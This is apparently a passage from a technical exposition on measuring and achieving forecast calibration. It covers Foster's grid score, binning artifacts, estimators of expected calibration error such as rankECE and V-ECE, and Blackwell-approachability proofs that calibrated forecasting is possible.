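Mannor and Stoltz also give a version for a finite grid, which they describe as less ambitious. It still contains a limit, but the quantity inside the limit is essentially Foster's score, which a checker can calculate after any round. But unlike the main definition, the grid version allows the error of 0.1 that arises with $m=5$ when the chance of rain is always 40%.

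A third version in their paper considers every possible set of forecasts, not just intervals, and requires the largest of the averages to converge to zero. On a grid, the worst set is either all the levels at which it rained too often or all those at which it rained too seldom. In the 100-day record, it rained on 6 more days than forecast at the 0.3 level and on 3 fewer at the 0.5 level, so the largest average is 0.06. The calibration score adds the two errors together, which gives 0.09. In general, the largest average is at least half the calibration score and never exceeds it, so a low score rules out a large average error on any group of levels.

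### Opposite errors in the same bin

A binning artifact is a feature of a calibration measurement that comes from how someone grouped the forecasts, not from the forecasts and outcomes themselves. Under Foster's definition, the checker of a grid record chooses no bins, which rules out three of the five common binning artifacts but leaves the other two.

The most serious artifact is cancellation. The definition by Abernethy and colleagues lets the forecaster announce any number. With $\varepsilon=0.1$, it groups forecasts between 0.45 and 0.55 under the multiple 0.5. A forecaster might say 0.46 on 50 days, all rainy, and 0.54 on another 50 days, all dry. It rained on half of the 100 days, so the gap is zero, and subtracting $\varepsilon/2$ gives a rate of −0.05.

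Both 0.46 and 0.54 are permitted forecasts on Foster's grid with $m=25$. With a separate level for each, the score is

$$0.5\times|1-0.46|+0.5\times|0-0.54|=0.54,$$

compared with a slack of 0.02.

Narrower intervals don't fix this, because they bring the forecasts in a bin closer together but the outcomes are still 0 and 1. With $\varepsilon=0.05$, the forecaster can produce the same effect by saying 0.49 and 0.51, which hides an error of 0.51. With $\varepsilon=0.01$, she can say 0.498 and 0.502, which hides an error of 0.502.

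Hanada and Futami (2026), in *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels*, list the error from binning among those that an estimate of calibration has to account for. *Why Constants Matter in Distribution Testing* (2026) derives a general inequality showing that binning "can only reduce the apparent calibration error" of a model. The same reasoning applies to a finite record if the checker compares the frequency in each bin with the average forecast there. Merging two levels can then lower the score but can't raise it, because the absolute value of a sum is never larger than the sum of the absolute values.

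On a grid, all the rounds at a level have the same forecast, so errors of different forecasts can't cancel. If the forecaster with 0.46 and 0.54 had been allowed only multiples of 0.1, she would have said 0.5 on all 100 days and scored zero. This time zero would correctly describe the forecasts people heard, because they heard "50%" every day and it rained on half of the days. But they would have lost a useful pattern, since it always rained when she was inclined to say 0.46.

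### The number and placement of the bins

A different number of bins can produce a very different measurement, as it did in the reliability diagrams for Niamey. Dimitriadis, Gneiting and Jordan (2021), in *Stable reliability diagrams for probabilistic classifiers*, found that this instability remains a major issue even when the cases are spread evenly over the bins. The usual cause is a forecast value that occurs many times and falls on the boundary between two bins. They add that the instability also affects numerical measures of calibration and can occur even with a large data set.

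Some checkers use bins when they don't need to. In *Beyond 0–100*, Dai and Wang (2026) asked six language models to answer questions and state their confidence as a whole number from 0 to 100. This scale already has 101 separate levels, and the models used only 15 to 28 of them. Using the same answers and stated confidences from one set of multiple-choice questions, the binned calibration error of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 was 0.082 with 10 equal-width bins, 0.095 with 15 and 0.102 with 20. With 10 equally filled bins, it was 0.051.

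Keeping a pair of counters for each stated confidence would have removed the need to choose between kinds of bins. The score would have been at least 0.102, because each of the 20 equal-width bins merges several possible values, and merging can't raise this kind of score. Equally filled bins are particularly awkward here because each is supposed to hold 10% of the forecasts, but GPT-5.2 gave a confidence of 95 about 42% of the time across the study's three sets of questions.

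For a grid forecaster, any set of bins gives the same score as long as no bin contains two levels and the checker compares each frequency with the announced forecast. Under these conditions, a thousand narrow bins give the same score as five wide ones, because the extra bins are empty. The score does depend on $m$, because a forecaster on a grid with $m=10$ announces different numbers from one on a grid with $m=5$, so the two scores belong to different records.

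### Midpoints that nobody announced

Anybody who uses bins also has to choose, as the psychologists did, whether to compare the observed frequency with the bin's midpoint or with its average forecast. NOAA's *Probability Verification*, a page of reliability diagrams from the US weather and ocean agency, uses bins 10 percentage points wide with midpoints of 5%, 15% and so on up to 95%. The forecasts of someone who rounds to multiples of 10% would never equal these midpoints. Compared with the midpoint, a perfect record at 30% would appear to be off by 5 percentage points, in a direction that depends on whether 30% is counted in the 20–30% bin or the 30–40% bin.

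Comparing observed frequencies with interval midpoints can make the worse forecaster look better. Suppose two forecasters in different towns each say 0.46 on 100 days. It rains on 46 of those days in the first town and on 50 in the second. Both forecasts fall in the interval with midpoint 0.5, so the first forecaster has a gap of 0.04 and the second has none, even though the first forecaster's 0.46 exactly matched the frequency of rain.

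Plaud, Saillenfest and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Recalibrating Probabilistic Classifiers from One-Bit Threshold Queries*, study models whose probabilities are hidden, so that an evaluator can learn only whether a probability is above a chosen threshold. The evaluator can count the cases that fall between two thresholds but cannot see where they lie, and so has to use the midpoint in place of each hidden forecast. This adds an error of up to half the width of the bin. On Foster's grid, the error is zero because the midpoint is the number the forecaster announced. The error is also zero for the method that Abernethy and colleagues constructed, but it need not be zero under their definition, which also allows forecasts between the multiples of $\varepsilon$.

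### Nearly equal forecasts

Edges are harder to get rid of. In the cancellation example, change the forecast on the 50 rainy days from 0.46 to 0.44. It now belongs to the interval around 0.4, and the sum of the gaps, before any subtraction, jumps from 0 to

$$0.5\times|0.4-1|+0.5\times|0.5-0|=0.55.$$

Nobody would plan a picnic differently because of those two percentage points.

With a grid, the checker no longer has to deal with bin edges, but the forecaster still does. If she thinks the chance of rain is 39.9% and the grid has $m=5$, the nearest permitted forecast is 0.3. If she thinks it is 40.1%, the nearest is 0.5, so a difference of 0.2 percentage points in her opinion changes her forecast by 20 percentage points.

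A finer grid reduces that distance, but the score can still jump when forecasts move to a neighbouring level. Suppose a forecaster on the grid with $m=25$ says 0.50 on 100 days, of which 50 are rainy. Her score is 0. If she had said 0.54 on only the dry days, her score would be $0.5\times0.5+0.5\times0.54=0.52$. On a grid with $m=1001$, the neighbouring level is only about 0.001 away, but moving the dry days to it would still raise the score from 0 to just over 0.5.

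It is debatable whether such a record deserves a bad score. Under a literal reading of the definition it does, because it always rained after a forecast of 0.50 and never after one of 0.54. But most people would treat the two forecasts as the same, and for them the record is as good as one with 0.50 throughout. As in the cancellation example, putting both forecasts in one bin hides an error that scoring them separately counts in full. Later definitions avoid the jump in the score by counting nearby forecasts almost together.

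### Levels with few rounds

The other artifact that remains comes from small numbers. Toss a fair coin ten times and forecast 0.5 for heads each time. No forecast could be better, but exactly five heads come up only about a quarter of the time. The expected gap is

$$\mathbb{E}\left|\frac{K}{10}-\frac12\right|=\frac{252}{2048}\approx0.12,$$

where $K$ is the number of heads. The gap before taking absolute values is zero on average, since too many heads are as likely as too few. But the score counts both as errors, so luck pushes it upwards. With 100 tosses the expected gap is about 0.04, and with 1,000 it is about 0.013. Halving it takes four times as many rounds.

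More levels don't average this out. Plaud and colleagues point out that in their estimator the noise adds up across the bins, because the formula sums absolute values, and the same is true of Foster's score. Take again the 1,000 days spread evenly over the levels, with a forecaster who knows the exact chance of rain. If that chance is always a permitted forecast and the days are independent, her expected score depends on the grid as follows:

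| $m$ | Days at each level | Slack | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 200 | 0.1 | about 0.02 |
| 10 | 100 | 0.05 | about 0.03 |
| 20 | 50 | 0.025 | about 0.04 |
| 100 | 10 | 0.005 | about 0.10 |

With 100 levels, this ideal forecaster's expected score is twenty times the slack. Someone comparing her with a mediocre forecaster who uses a coarser grid could easily prefer the mediocre one.

The meteorology paper *Increasing the Reliability of Reliability Diagrams* (Bröcker and Smith, 2006) uses resampling to find how far a reliable forecaster's frequencies would stray by chance, and draws the result as bars on the diagram. The same method works for the score, and for a grid record it needs only the counters $n_i$. A simulation draws $n_i$ artificial outcomes at each level, each with probability $M(i)$ of being 1, and calculates the score. Repeating this a thousand times shows where the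 real score falls among the artificial ones.

A perfectly calibrated forecaster who used each of the five levels as often as the forecaster in the 100-day record would score about 0.07 on average, with a standard deviation of about 0.03, so the actual score of 0.09 could easily be luck. The individual levels are more informative. At 0.3, the 15 rainy days are about 2.4 standard deviations above the expected 9, which is suspicious, although one of five levels will sometimes deviate this much by chance. At 0.5, the 7 rainy days are only 1.3 standard deviations below the expected 10.

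The calculation assumes that the days are independent. Dimitriadis and colleagues give a similar caveat for their bands. In Foster's setting, there may be no probabilities behind the outcomes, and then 0.12 is the correct score for a record with that gap. The upward bias matters when someone uses the score to judge how good the forecaster is in general.

The bias shrinks as the record grows, because the regularly used levels of a fixed grid accumulate more rounds. When forecasts never repeat, no level accumulates rounds, so the bias need not shrink. Chatterjee and Barber give a precise version of the result that no method can reliably estimate the calibration error of an arbitrary model without further assumptions. Their version applies only to models whose possible forecasts fill a whole interval, so it doesn't cover forecasts restricted to a grid.

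### Who does the rounding

Either the forecaster or the checker has to treat different probabilities as the same, or there would be nothing to count. If the checker does it, the size of the resulting error depends on the record and can't be determined from the binned score.

If the forecaster rounds the forecasts, they are less precise, but everybody knows before the first forecast how large the rounding error can be. The rounding adds at most this amount, the slack, to the average gap.

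This holds only if the forecaster announces the rounded numbers themselves. If a checker rounds someone else's forecasts of 0.46 and 0.54 to 0.5 before applying Foster's formula, the checker is binning again and will report a score of zero.

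## Forecasts that can take any value: estimating calibration error from samples

A machine-learning classifier usually doesn't round its forecasts, so they almost never repeat and Foster's counters don't help. People who evaluate classifiers therefore work in the sampling setting, where the model is fixed and the cases are independent, and try to estimate how miscalibrated the model is on the whole population.

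### The population error and its binned estimate

As before, $Z$ is the model's forecast on a randomly drawn case and $Y$ is the outcome. The gap at a forecast $z$ is

$$r(z)=\mathbb{E}[Y\mid Z=z]-z,$$

which is positive if the event happens more often than forecast. The ECE is the average absolute gap, and the squared ECE is the average squared gap:

$$\mathrm{ECE}=\mathbb{E}\,|r(Z)|,\qquad \mathrm{ECE}_2=\mathbb{E}\left[r(Z)^2\right].$$

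Suppose an overconfident model's forecasts are spread evenly between 0 and 1, while the true probability is always halfway between the forecast and 0.5. When the forecast is 0.9, the event happens 70% of the time. The true probability minus the forecast $z$ is $0.25-0.5z$, so the ECE (the average absolute gap) is 0.125 and the squared ECE (the average squared gap) is about 0.021.

Anyone who knew the function $r$ could calculate both numbers, but a sample gives only one outcome at each forecast. The usual solution is to cut the range from 0 to 1 into $K$ bins and compare averages:

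$$\widehat{\mathrm{ECE}}=\sum_{j=1}^{K}\frac{n_j}{n}\left|\bar Y_j-\bar Z_j\right|.$$

Here $n_j$ is how many of the $n$ cases fall in bin $j$, $\bar Y_j$ is the frequency of the event among them, and $\bar Z_j$ is their average forecast. The squared version replaces the absolute value with a square. This is the same calculation as Foster's score, except that the cases in a bin no longer share a forecast.

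### A binned error of zero for a very bad model

The binned estimate can be wrong even with unlimited data. *Verified Uncertainty Calibration* (Kumar, Liang and Ma, 2019) shows that for any set of bins fixed in advance, there is a population on which the binned error is zero but the true error is at least 0.49.

Their construction puts all the forecasts in a narrow range around 0.5, say from 0.49 to 0.51. If this range lies inside one bin, the event always happens when the forecast is below 0.5 and never happens when it is above. The average forecast and the frequency in the bin are then both 0.5, so the binned error is zero. But the outcome is certain at every forecast, and the model is wrong by at least 0.49 each time. If the range covers several bins, the event always happens in the lower part of each bin and never in the upper part, with the dividing point chosen so that the frequency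 equals the average forecast.

The same cancellation can occur in a finite record, but here it occurs in the population itself, so collecting more cases doesn't help. Changing the bins might help. A bin edge at 0.5 would reveal the error in the first version, but the errors in some other population would cancel within the new bins.

Kumar and colleagues also proved that splitting bins into smaller ones never moves the binned error in the population further from the true error. They tested the effect of using more bins on a neural network that classifies photographs from ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled images. They corrected the network's probabilities with Platt scaling, which fits an S-shaped curve to outcomes, and then measured the calibration error on 25,000 images. With 15 bins, the usual number at the time, the root-mean-square calibration error appeared to be about 0.02.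 From the results with more bins, they concluded that it was at least twice that.

### Too few bins or too many

Using more bins doesn't always improve an estimate made from a sample, because noise pushes the estimate up, as it does on a grid with many levels. For the squared version, Chatterjee and Barber show that with $K$ bins and $n$ forecasts, noise can change the expected estimate by up to $K/n$. For a perfectly calibrated model with evenly spread forecasts and equal-width bins, the excess is about $K/(6n)$ unless $K$ is close to $n$.

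The overconfident model shows both effects. Its true squared ECE is 0.0208, and with 1,000 cases the binned results would be as follows:

| Bins | Binned error in the population | Expected estimate from 1,000 cases |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.0003 |
| 2 | 0.0156 | 0.0161 |
| 10 | 0.0206 | 0.0229 |
| 50 | 0.0208 | 0.0323 |
| 100 | 0.0208 | 0.0437 |

With one bin the model looks perfectly calibrated, because its forecasts are too low in one half of the range and too high in the other, and the errors cancel. Ten bins reveal 99% of the error. More bins add almost nothing but noise, and with 100 bins the estimate is twice the true error. A rise in the estimate as bins are added is therefore not enough, alone, to show whether the bins are revealing hidden errors or adding noise.

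Tests for miscalibration have the same difficulty. According to *Why Constants Matter in Distribution Testing*, the signal-to-noise ratio with $n$ cases and $K$ bins is proportional to $n/\sqrt{K}$, once the bins are narrow enough to show the error. A test with four times as many bins therefore needs twice as many cases to have the same chance of detecting the error.

A sensible compromise exists if the gap changes smoothly, meaning that the gaps at any two forecasts differ by at most a fixed multiple of the distance between the forecasts. In Hanada and Futami's analysis, the error from binning then shrinks like $1/K$ and the sampling error grows like $\sqrt{K/n}$. The best balance is about $n^{1/3}$ bins, which is 10 bins for 1,000 cases and 100 for a million. The total error shrinks like $n^{-1/3}$, so halving it takes eight times as many cases. But Kumar and colleagues point out that nobody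 can verify the smoothness assumption in practice.

### Why no estimator works for every population

A cleverer estimator can't remove the need for an assumption. Let $\hat E_n$ be any rule that turns $n$ cases into an estimate of the squared ECE, and suppose that the model's possible forecasts fill some interval around a probability $c$. Chatterjee and Barber prove that

$$\sup_P\left|\mathbb{E}_P[\hat E_n]-\mathrm{ECE}_2(P)\right|\ \ge\ \frac{c(1-c)}{2},$$

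where the supremum is over all populations $P$. In words, there are populations on which the estimator's average result is wrong by an amount at least arbitrarily close to $c(1-c)/2$. At $c=0.5$ that is 0.125, six times the squared ECE of the overconfident model. The sample size doesn't appear on the right-hand side, so a larger sample doesn't improve the bound.

The proof compares two populations. In the first, all the forecasts are very close to $c$, and each event happens with exactly the forecast probability, so the model is perfectly calibrated and its squared ECE is zero.

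The second population is a huge pool of $M$ cases drawn from the first, with their outcomes recorded. New cases are drawn at random from this pool, with replacement. No two cases in the pool have the same forecast, so the forecast determines the outcome. The squared gap is therefore $(Y-Z)^2$, which averages about $c(1-c)$, or 0.25 when $c=0.5$.

A sample from the pool looks like a sample from the first population unless the same case is drawn twice. The chance of that is at most $n(n-1)/(2M)$, or about 0.05% for 1,000 draws from a pool of a billion. Any estimator must therefore give nearly the same average result for both populations, although the true values are 0 and $c(1-c)$. At best, it can estimate the midpoint and be wrong by $c(1-c)/2$ in both cases. The same argument applies to a larger sample if the pool is also made larger.

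When the pool is sorted by forecast, it alternates rapidly and irregularly between cases where the forecast was too low and cases where it was too high. A sample of 1,000 contains only one in a million of these cases, so neighbouring forecasts in the sample are about a million pool cases apart, and the evaluator can't see the pattern between them. If forecasts repeated, the evaluator could compare several outcomes for the same forecast and see that they always agreed.

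One could object that the second model isn't really bad, because nobody could exploit the pattern without the complete list of a billion outcomes. This is a reasonable objection to using the ECE and one motivation for smooth calibration error, which treats nearby forecasts almost as if they were the same. But the objection doesn't help anyone who has promised to report the ECE itself.

### Multiplying neighbouring residuals

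Chatterjee and Barber propose an estimator called rankECE that has no bins and no settings to choose. It starts from a fact about two cases with the same forecast. Call $Y-Z$ the residual of a case. If $Y$ and $Y'$ are independent outcomes at the same forecast $Z$, then

$$\mathbb{E}\left[(Y-Z)(Y'-Z)\mid Z\right]=r(Z)^2.$$

The product of the two residuals equals the squared gap on average, because the outcomes are independent and their random parts average out. Squaring a single residual wouldn't work, because the result would also include the randomness of the outcome. For a calibrated forecast of 0.5, for example, the gap is zero but the squared residual is always 0.25.

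Since forecasts don't repeat, rankECE uses the nearest available substitute. Sort the cases by forecast, multiply each residual by the next one, add up the products and divide by $n$:

$$\widehat{\mathrm{rankECE}}=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n-1}\left(Y_{(i)}-Z_{(i)}\right)\left(Y_{(i+1)}-Z_{(i+1)}\right).$$

The subscript $(i)$ denotes the case with the $i$-th smallest forecast. Here is the calculation for four cases:

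| Forecast | Outcome | Residual | Product with the next residual |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.56 |
| 0.3 | 1 | 0.7 | −0.49 |
| 0.7 | 0 | −0.7 | 0.56 |
| 0.8 | 0 | −0.8 | – |

The products add up to 0.63, and dividing by 4 gives about 0.16. The first and last pairs indicate that the model is badly wrong, in opposite directions at the two ends. The middle pair compares 0.3 with 0.7, which are far apart. With 1,000 evenly spread forecasts, neighbours are only about 0.001 apart on average, and one bad pair has little effect on the estimate.

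If the outcomes had been 1, 0, 1, 0 instead, the products would have been −0.24, −0.09 and −0.24, and the result about −0.14. The estimate can be negative even though the squared error it estimates can't be. A negative value means that the sample shows no consistent miscalibration among neighbouring forecasts.

The expected value of rankECE is never negative and never above the squared ECE. How far below it can be depends on the total variation of the gap, meaning the total distance that $r(z)$ travels up and down as $z$ goes from 0 to 1. Writing $V$ for this distance, the shortfall is at most

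$$\frac{V+1}{n}.$$

For the overconfident model, the gap falls steadily from 0.25 to −0.25, so $V=0.5$. With 1,000 cases, the shortfall is at most 0.0015, compared with a true value of 0.0208. In the pool of a billion cases, $V$ is so large that the bound is useless, as it must be given the impossibility result. For any fixed model and population, rankECE converges to the squared ECE, but we can't know how many cases that takes without a limit on $V$.

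These results concern the expected value, but an estimate from a single sample also varies by chance. Chatterjee and Barber's guarantee for all models is quite loose. With 10,000 cases, it puts the estimate within about 0.03 of its expected value 95% of the time, and 0.03 is more than the overconfident model's squared ECE. Typical errors are much smaller. For a calibrated model with evenly spread forecasts, their large-sample formula gives a standard deviation of about 0.0018. Even so, a model with a gap of 0.04 at every forecast has a squared ECE of only 0.0016, so 10,000 cases may not be enough to distinguish it from a perfectly calibrated one.

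### rankECE against bins

A square wave gives the clearest comparison between rankECE and binning. Suppose the model's forecasts alternate between 0.2 too low and 0.2 too high, for 25 full cycles across their range. The squared ECE is then 0.04. With 2,000 cases, the expected rankECE is at least 0.0295. With ten bins, the binned error in the population is at most 0.016, because most of the errors cancel within the bins. But rankECE also fails if the waves are too narrow for the sample. With 100 times as many cycles as cases, its expected value is practically zero.

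Chatterjee and Barber ran simulations with nine other relationships between forecast and probability, ranging from a straight line to waves that get narrower and narrower. They compared rankECE with the binned estimate using 10, $n^{1/3}$, $\sqrt n$ or $n/20$ bins, repeated each experiment 100 times, and plotted the average ratio of each estimate to the true squared ECE. The ratio for rankECE approached 1 quickly in every setting. The binned estimate with ten bins failed when the relationship oscillated. With $n^{1/3}$ or $\sqrt n$ bins, it eventually worked, but needed much larger samples for the more complicated curves.

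With $n/20$ bins, the estimate stayed too high however large the sample was, because each bin always holds about 20 cases. The size of the excess follows from the paper's formula for the bias. For one of the paper's simpler curves, a quadratic with a squared ECE of about 0.035, the noise adds about 0.01, so the estimate is nearly 30% too high even with a million cases.

They also tested four pretrained language models that judge whether an Amazon review is positive, using samples of 100 to 10,000 reviews. Again rankECE came closest to the reference value for all four models. An estimate with ten bins did well for two of the models but not for the other two. Results on Yelp reviews were similar. This evidence is weaker than the simulations because nobody knows the true calibration error of a real model. The reference value was itself a binned estimate, corrected for noise and computed from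 50,000 reviews, so it would miss any errors that cancel out within a bin.

### A fitted classifier in place of the bins

In *V-ECE*, Berta, Braun and colleagues (2026) estimate the absolute ECE as well as the squared one. Their four-step method replaces the histogram of outcomes, a crude way of predicting the outcome from the forecast, with a better predictor.

1. Divide the cases at random into five parts.
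2. On four of the parts, fit a second classifier that predicts the outcome using only the first model's forecast.
3. On the remaining part, check whether the second classifier's probability is above or below the original forecast. If it is above, record $Y-Z$. If it is below, record $Z-Y$.
4. Repeat until each part has had its turn, and average all the recorded values.

Suppose the model predicts 0.7 and the event happens 60% of the time. If the second classifier predicts 0.65, the recorded value is $Z-Y$, which averages $0.7-0.6=0.1$, the absolute gap. The average would be the same if the second classifier predicted 0.2, because all that matters is whether its prediction is above or below 0.7. If it wrongly predicted 0.72, the recorded value would be $Y-Z$, which averages $-0.1$. Such mistakes are most likely where the gap is small, and there they change the estimate little.

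The squared ECE is harder to estimate. V-ECE estimates it by how much the second classifier improves the Brier score, so that classifier has to predict the probability accurately, not just whether it is above or below the forecast.

The second classifier never sees the outcomes on which it is judged, so it can't profit from fitting their noise. The expected result is therefore never above the true error, however poor the classifier is. (In practice Berta and colleagues replace negative results with zero, which can push the average slightly above the truth when the model is nearly calibrated.)

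To test the method on realistic models with a known calibration error, they took 176 binary classifiers trained on real data sets and used a separate machine-learning model to learn how often the event happened at each forecast. They then drew new outcomes from those learned probabilities, so the true error was known. The median ECE was only 0.012. In the median case, V-ECE recovered 84% of the absolute ECE but only 37% of the squared ECE. V-ECE and its variants overestimated the absolute ECE in 13–34% of the trials, whereas most estimators that fit and evaluate on the same cases overestimated it in 69–98%.

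For the absolute ECE, binning did better in this test than its reputation suggests. The ordinary binned estimate with 15 equally filled bins was about as accurate as the recommended version of V-ECE, with no statistically significant difference. A simpler variant of V-ECE, which uses a three-parameter curve as the second classifier, was slightly more accurate than both. For the squared ECE, V-ECE was clearly more accurate than any of the binned estimates.

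V-ECE still depends on the second classifier. If that classifier picks sides no better than a coin toss, the estimate averages zero, whatever the true error is. This would happen with the pool of a billion cases, where nothing in the sample indicates the right side for a new forecast. A low result can therefore mean either that the original model is well calibrated or that the second classifier failed to detect its miscalibration. The expected value of rankECE has the same limitation. Apart from luck in the sample, a high value of either measure is evidence of miscalibration, but a low value is reassuring only if we assume that the gap doesn't fluctuate too quickly.

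### Rounding the forecasts before use

A developer can avoid the impossibility result by making the model round its forecasts to a fixed grid before anyone uses them.

Kumar and colleagues build the rounding into the model. They fit a smooth correction to the model's probabilities, divide the corrected values into $B$ equally filled bins, and output the average corrected value in each bin. An older method, histogram binning, outputs the frequency of the event in each bin instead. Because those frequencies are noisy, histogram binning needs a number of cases proportional to $B/\varepsilon^2$ to bring the calibration error down to $\varepsilon$. The new method needs roughly $B+1/\varepsilon^2$. With 100 bins and a target of 0.05, that is 500 cases instead of 40,000, ignoring constants and logarithms.

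Rounding lets us check the calibration of the rounded forecasts, but not of the original ones. The model with forecasts between 0.49 and 0.51 becomes perfectly calibrated if its forecasts are all rounded to 0.5, but its original forecasts are as bad as before. A hospital that checks the rounded probabilities and then shows its doctors the unrounded ones has not checked the forecasts its doctors see.

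The information lost in rounding tends to raise the Brier score, although Kumar and colleagues show that the increase is small if there are many bins. More bins in turn require more cases to check. They recommend a correction from meteorology that subtracts the expected effect of noise from the squared gap at each level:

$$\left(\rho(i)-M(i)\right)^2-\frac{\rho(i)\left(1-\rho(i)\right)}{n_i-1}.$$

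This equals the average product of residuals over all pairs of cases at the level, so it uses the same idea as rankECE but pairs cases with identical forecasts instead of neighbouring ones. With the correction, the number of cases needed to estimate the squared error grows like $\sqrt B$ instead of $B$. If the days in the 100-day record are treated as independent, the correction lowers the squared score from 0.0165 to about 0.007, so luck alone would be expected to add more than half of the original score.

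No such correction can be exact for the absolute gap. Berta and colleagues show this for a model that always predicts 0.5 when the event has an unknown probability $\theta$. The expected value of any estimator based on $n$ outcomes is a polynomial in $\theta$, but the true error $|\theta-0.5|$ is not a polynomial because it has a corner at $\theta=0.5$. Some bias is therefore unavoidable even when the forecast can take only one value, though in that case it shrinks towards zero as $n$ grows.

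## Foster's forecasting rule and why it works

Foster gives a short rule that a forecaster using a fixed grid can follow to bring her long-run calibration score down to the slack of $1/(2m)$ or lower, whatever the outcomes are. She chooses each forecast based on her past errors, so she needs only the two counters for each level and no knowledge of the weather.

### Errors that are averages

The level frequency $\rho(i)$ is awkward to follow from round to round. One rainy day changes it a lot if the forecaster has used the level twice, and hardly at all if she has used it a thousand times. Multiplying by the level's share removes the problem:

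$$\rho(i)\,I(i)=\frac1T\sum_{t:\,f_t=M(i)}X_t.$$

The right-hand side is an ordinary average over all $T$ rounds, in which a round counts as 1 if the forecast was $M(i)$ and the event happened, and as 0 otherwise. The deficit and the excess are averages too:

$$d(i)=\frac1T\sum_{t:\,f_t=M(i)}\left(\frac{i-1}{m}-X_t\right),\qquad e(i)=\frac1T\sum_{t:\,f_t=M(i)}\left(X_t-\frac im\right).$$

Each round's contribution depends only on that round's forecast and outcome, so Foster treats it as the payoff of one round of a game. The payoff is a list of $2m$ numbers, a deficit and an excess for each level. All of them are zero except the two for the level just announced.

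The smallest grid that shows how this works has $m=2$. The permitted forecasts are 0.25, with the interval from 0 to 0.5, and 0.75, with the interval from 0.5 to 1. A round has four possible payoffs:

| Forecast | Outcome | $d(1)$ | $e(1)$ | $d(2)$ | $e(2)$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1 | −1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 0 | 0 | −0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.75 | 1 | 0 | 0 | −0.5 | 0 |
| 0.75 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | −1 |

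Suppose a forecaster has announced 0.25 ten times, with 7 rainy days, and 0.75 ten times, with 4 rainy days. The average payoff over the 20 rounds is $(-0.35,\ 0.10,\ 0.05,\ -0.30)$. The two positive entries are the excess at the lower level, where it rained on 70% of the days, and the deficit at the upper level, where it rained on only 40%.

The word "payoff" is slightly misleading, because the forecaster wants every entry to be zero or negative. If they all are, every level frequency lies in its interval and the score is at most $1/(2m)$. Foster's target is therefore the set of all lists with no positive entry, called the negative orthant. The question is whether the forecaster can steer the average payoff into this set while an adversary chooses the outcomes.

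### Blackwell's theorem

When the payoff is a single number, the classical answer is von Neumann's minimax theorem. Two players have opposed interests, and each may randomize. If one player could guarantee a certain expected payoff by learning the opponent's odds before choosing her own, she can guarantee the same payoff without learning them.

This fails for lists of numbers. In a single round on the grid with $m=2$, a forecaster who knows that the chance of rain is 90% can announce 0.75, which gives an expected deficit of $0.5-0.9=-0.4$ and an expected excess of $0.9-1=-0.1$. If she knows that the chance is 20%, she can announce 0.25, and again neither expected value is positive. But no single way of choosing randomly between the two forecasts keeps every expected value at or below zero whether or not it rains. Any positive probability of announcing 0.25 gives a positive expected excess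 if it rains, and any positive probability of announcing 0.75 gives a positive expected deficit if it doesn't.

Blackwell's *An analog of the minimax theorem for vector payoffs* (1956) showed that a version of the result holds when the game is repeated. Abernethy and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with a game in which two players each pick a number between 0 and 1, and the first player wants the numbers to be equal. She can't ensure this in one round, but over many rounds she can copy the number her opponent picked in the previous round. Her total then differs from his only by her first number and his last one, so after $T$ rounds their averages are at most $1/T$ apart.

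A set is approachable if the player has a strategy that brings her average payoff arbitrarily close to it in the long run, whatever the opponent does. To state the theorem, let $c(i,j)$ be the payoff vector when the player picks $i$ and the opponent picks $j$, and let $c(p,q)$ be the expected payoff when they randomize with odds $p$ and $q$. The target set $C$ must be closed, which means that it includes its boundary, and convex, which means that the straight line between any two of its points stays inside it. Then

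$$C\ \text{is approachable}\quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad\text{for every } q \text{ there is a } p \text{ such that } c(p,q)\in C.$$

The condition on the right describes a much easier game, in which the opponent reveals his odds before the player moves. By Blackwell's theorem, a player who can succeed in that game can also succeed in the long run even when moving without knowing the odds.

### A forecaster who knows the chances

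Blackwell's theorem can now be used to prove that calibration is possible. Suppose the forecaster knows the chance $q$ of rain tomorrow and announces the midpoint of an interval that contains $q$. The expected deficit at that level is $\frac{i-1}{m}-q$ and the expected excess is $q-\frac im$, neither of which is positive. All the other entries are zero, so the expected payoff is in the target set. By Blackwell's theorem, a forecaster who doesn't know $q$ can still approach the set.

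Abernethy and colleagues and Mannor and Stoltz found versions of this argument independently of each other. Both used a different target from Foster's. In the version by Abernethy and colleagues, the forecaster announces the value $i/m$ with probability $w(i)$, where $i$ runs from 0 to $m$. The payoff vector has one entry for each value,

$$w(i)\left(y-\frac im\right),$$

where $y$ is the chance of rain. The target is the set of vectors whose entries have absolute values adding up to at most $1/(2m)$. If the forecaster knows $y$, she announces the nearest multiple of $1/m$ with certainty. With $m=10$ and a 34% chance of rain, she announces 0.3. The only non-zero entry is then 0.04, which is within the permitted 0.05. (The preprint gives $1/m$ as the largest possible distance to the nearest multiple, but it is $1/(2m)$, as the argument requires.)

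These payoffs are based on the forecaster's odds instead of the forecast she draws. The argument therefore has one more step, which is to show that over many rounds the actual errors at each level stay close to the errors expected from the odds. Abernethy and colleagues derive this from standard results about averages of random quantities.

The proof by Mannor and Stoltz is ten lines long and covers any finite number of outcomes. The payoff is the difference between two distributions, the announced one and the one that gives the actual outcome probability 1. Suppose that the forecast is 20% rain, 10% snow and 70% dry, and it snows. The payoff at that grid point is

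$$(0.2,\ 0.1,\ 0.7)-(0,\ 1,\ 0)=(0.2,\ -0.9,\ 0.7).$$

To meet the target, these vectors are averaged over the rounds at each grid point, and the sizes of the averages must add up to at most $\varepsilon$. A forecaster who knows the true distribution can meet it by announcing a grid point within $\varepsilon$ of that distribution. Blackwell's theorem then implies that a forecaster who doesn't know the distribution can still approach the target over time.

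The choice of target corresponds to the choice between scores. Carvajal's score is the distance from the average payoff to Foster's target, while the score that Gupta and Ramdas use is the distance to a target like that of Abernethy and colleagues. (Both distances add up absolute differences.)

An older argument uses only the ordinary minimax theorem. Hart found this proof in 1995 and published it in *Calibrated Forecasts* (2022), and Foster and Vohra give a version of it in their survey. They fix the number of rounds in advance and treat the forecaster's entire sequence of forecasts as one move in a single large game, and Nature's entire sequence of outcomes as another. The payoff is the calibration score at the end. If the forecaster knew Nature's strategy, she could calculate the chance of rain each day from the outcomes so far and announce the nearest grid value, which would give her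 a low score over a long enough record. By the minimax theorem, she therefore has a randomized strategy with a low expected score against every strategy of Nature.

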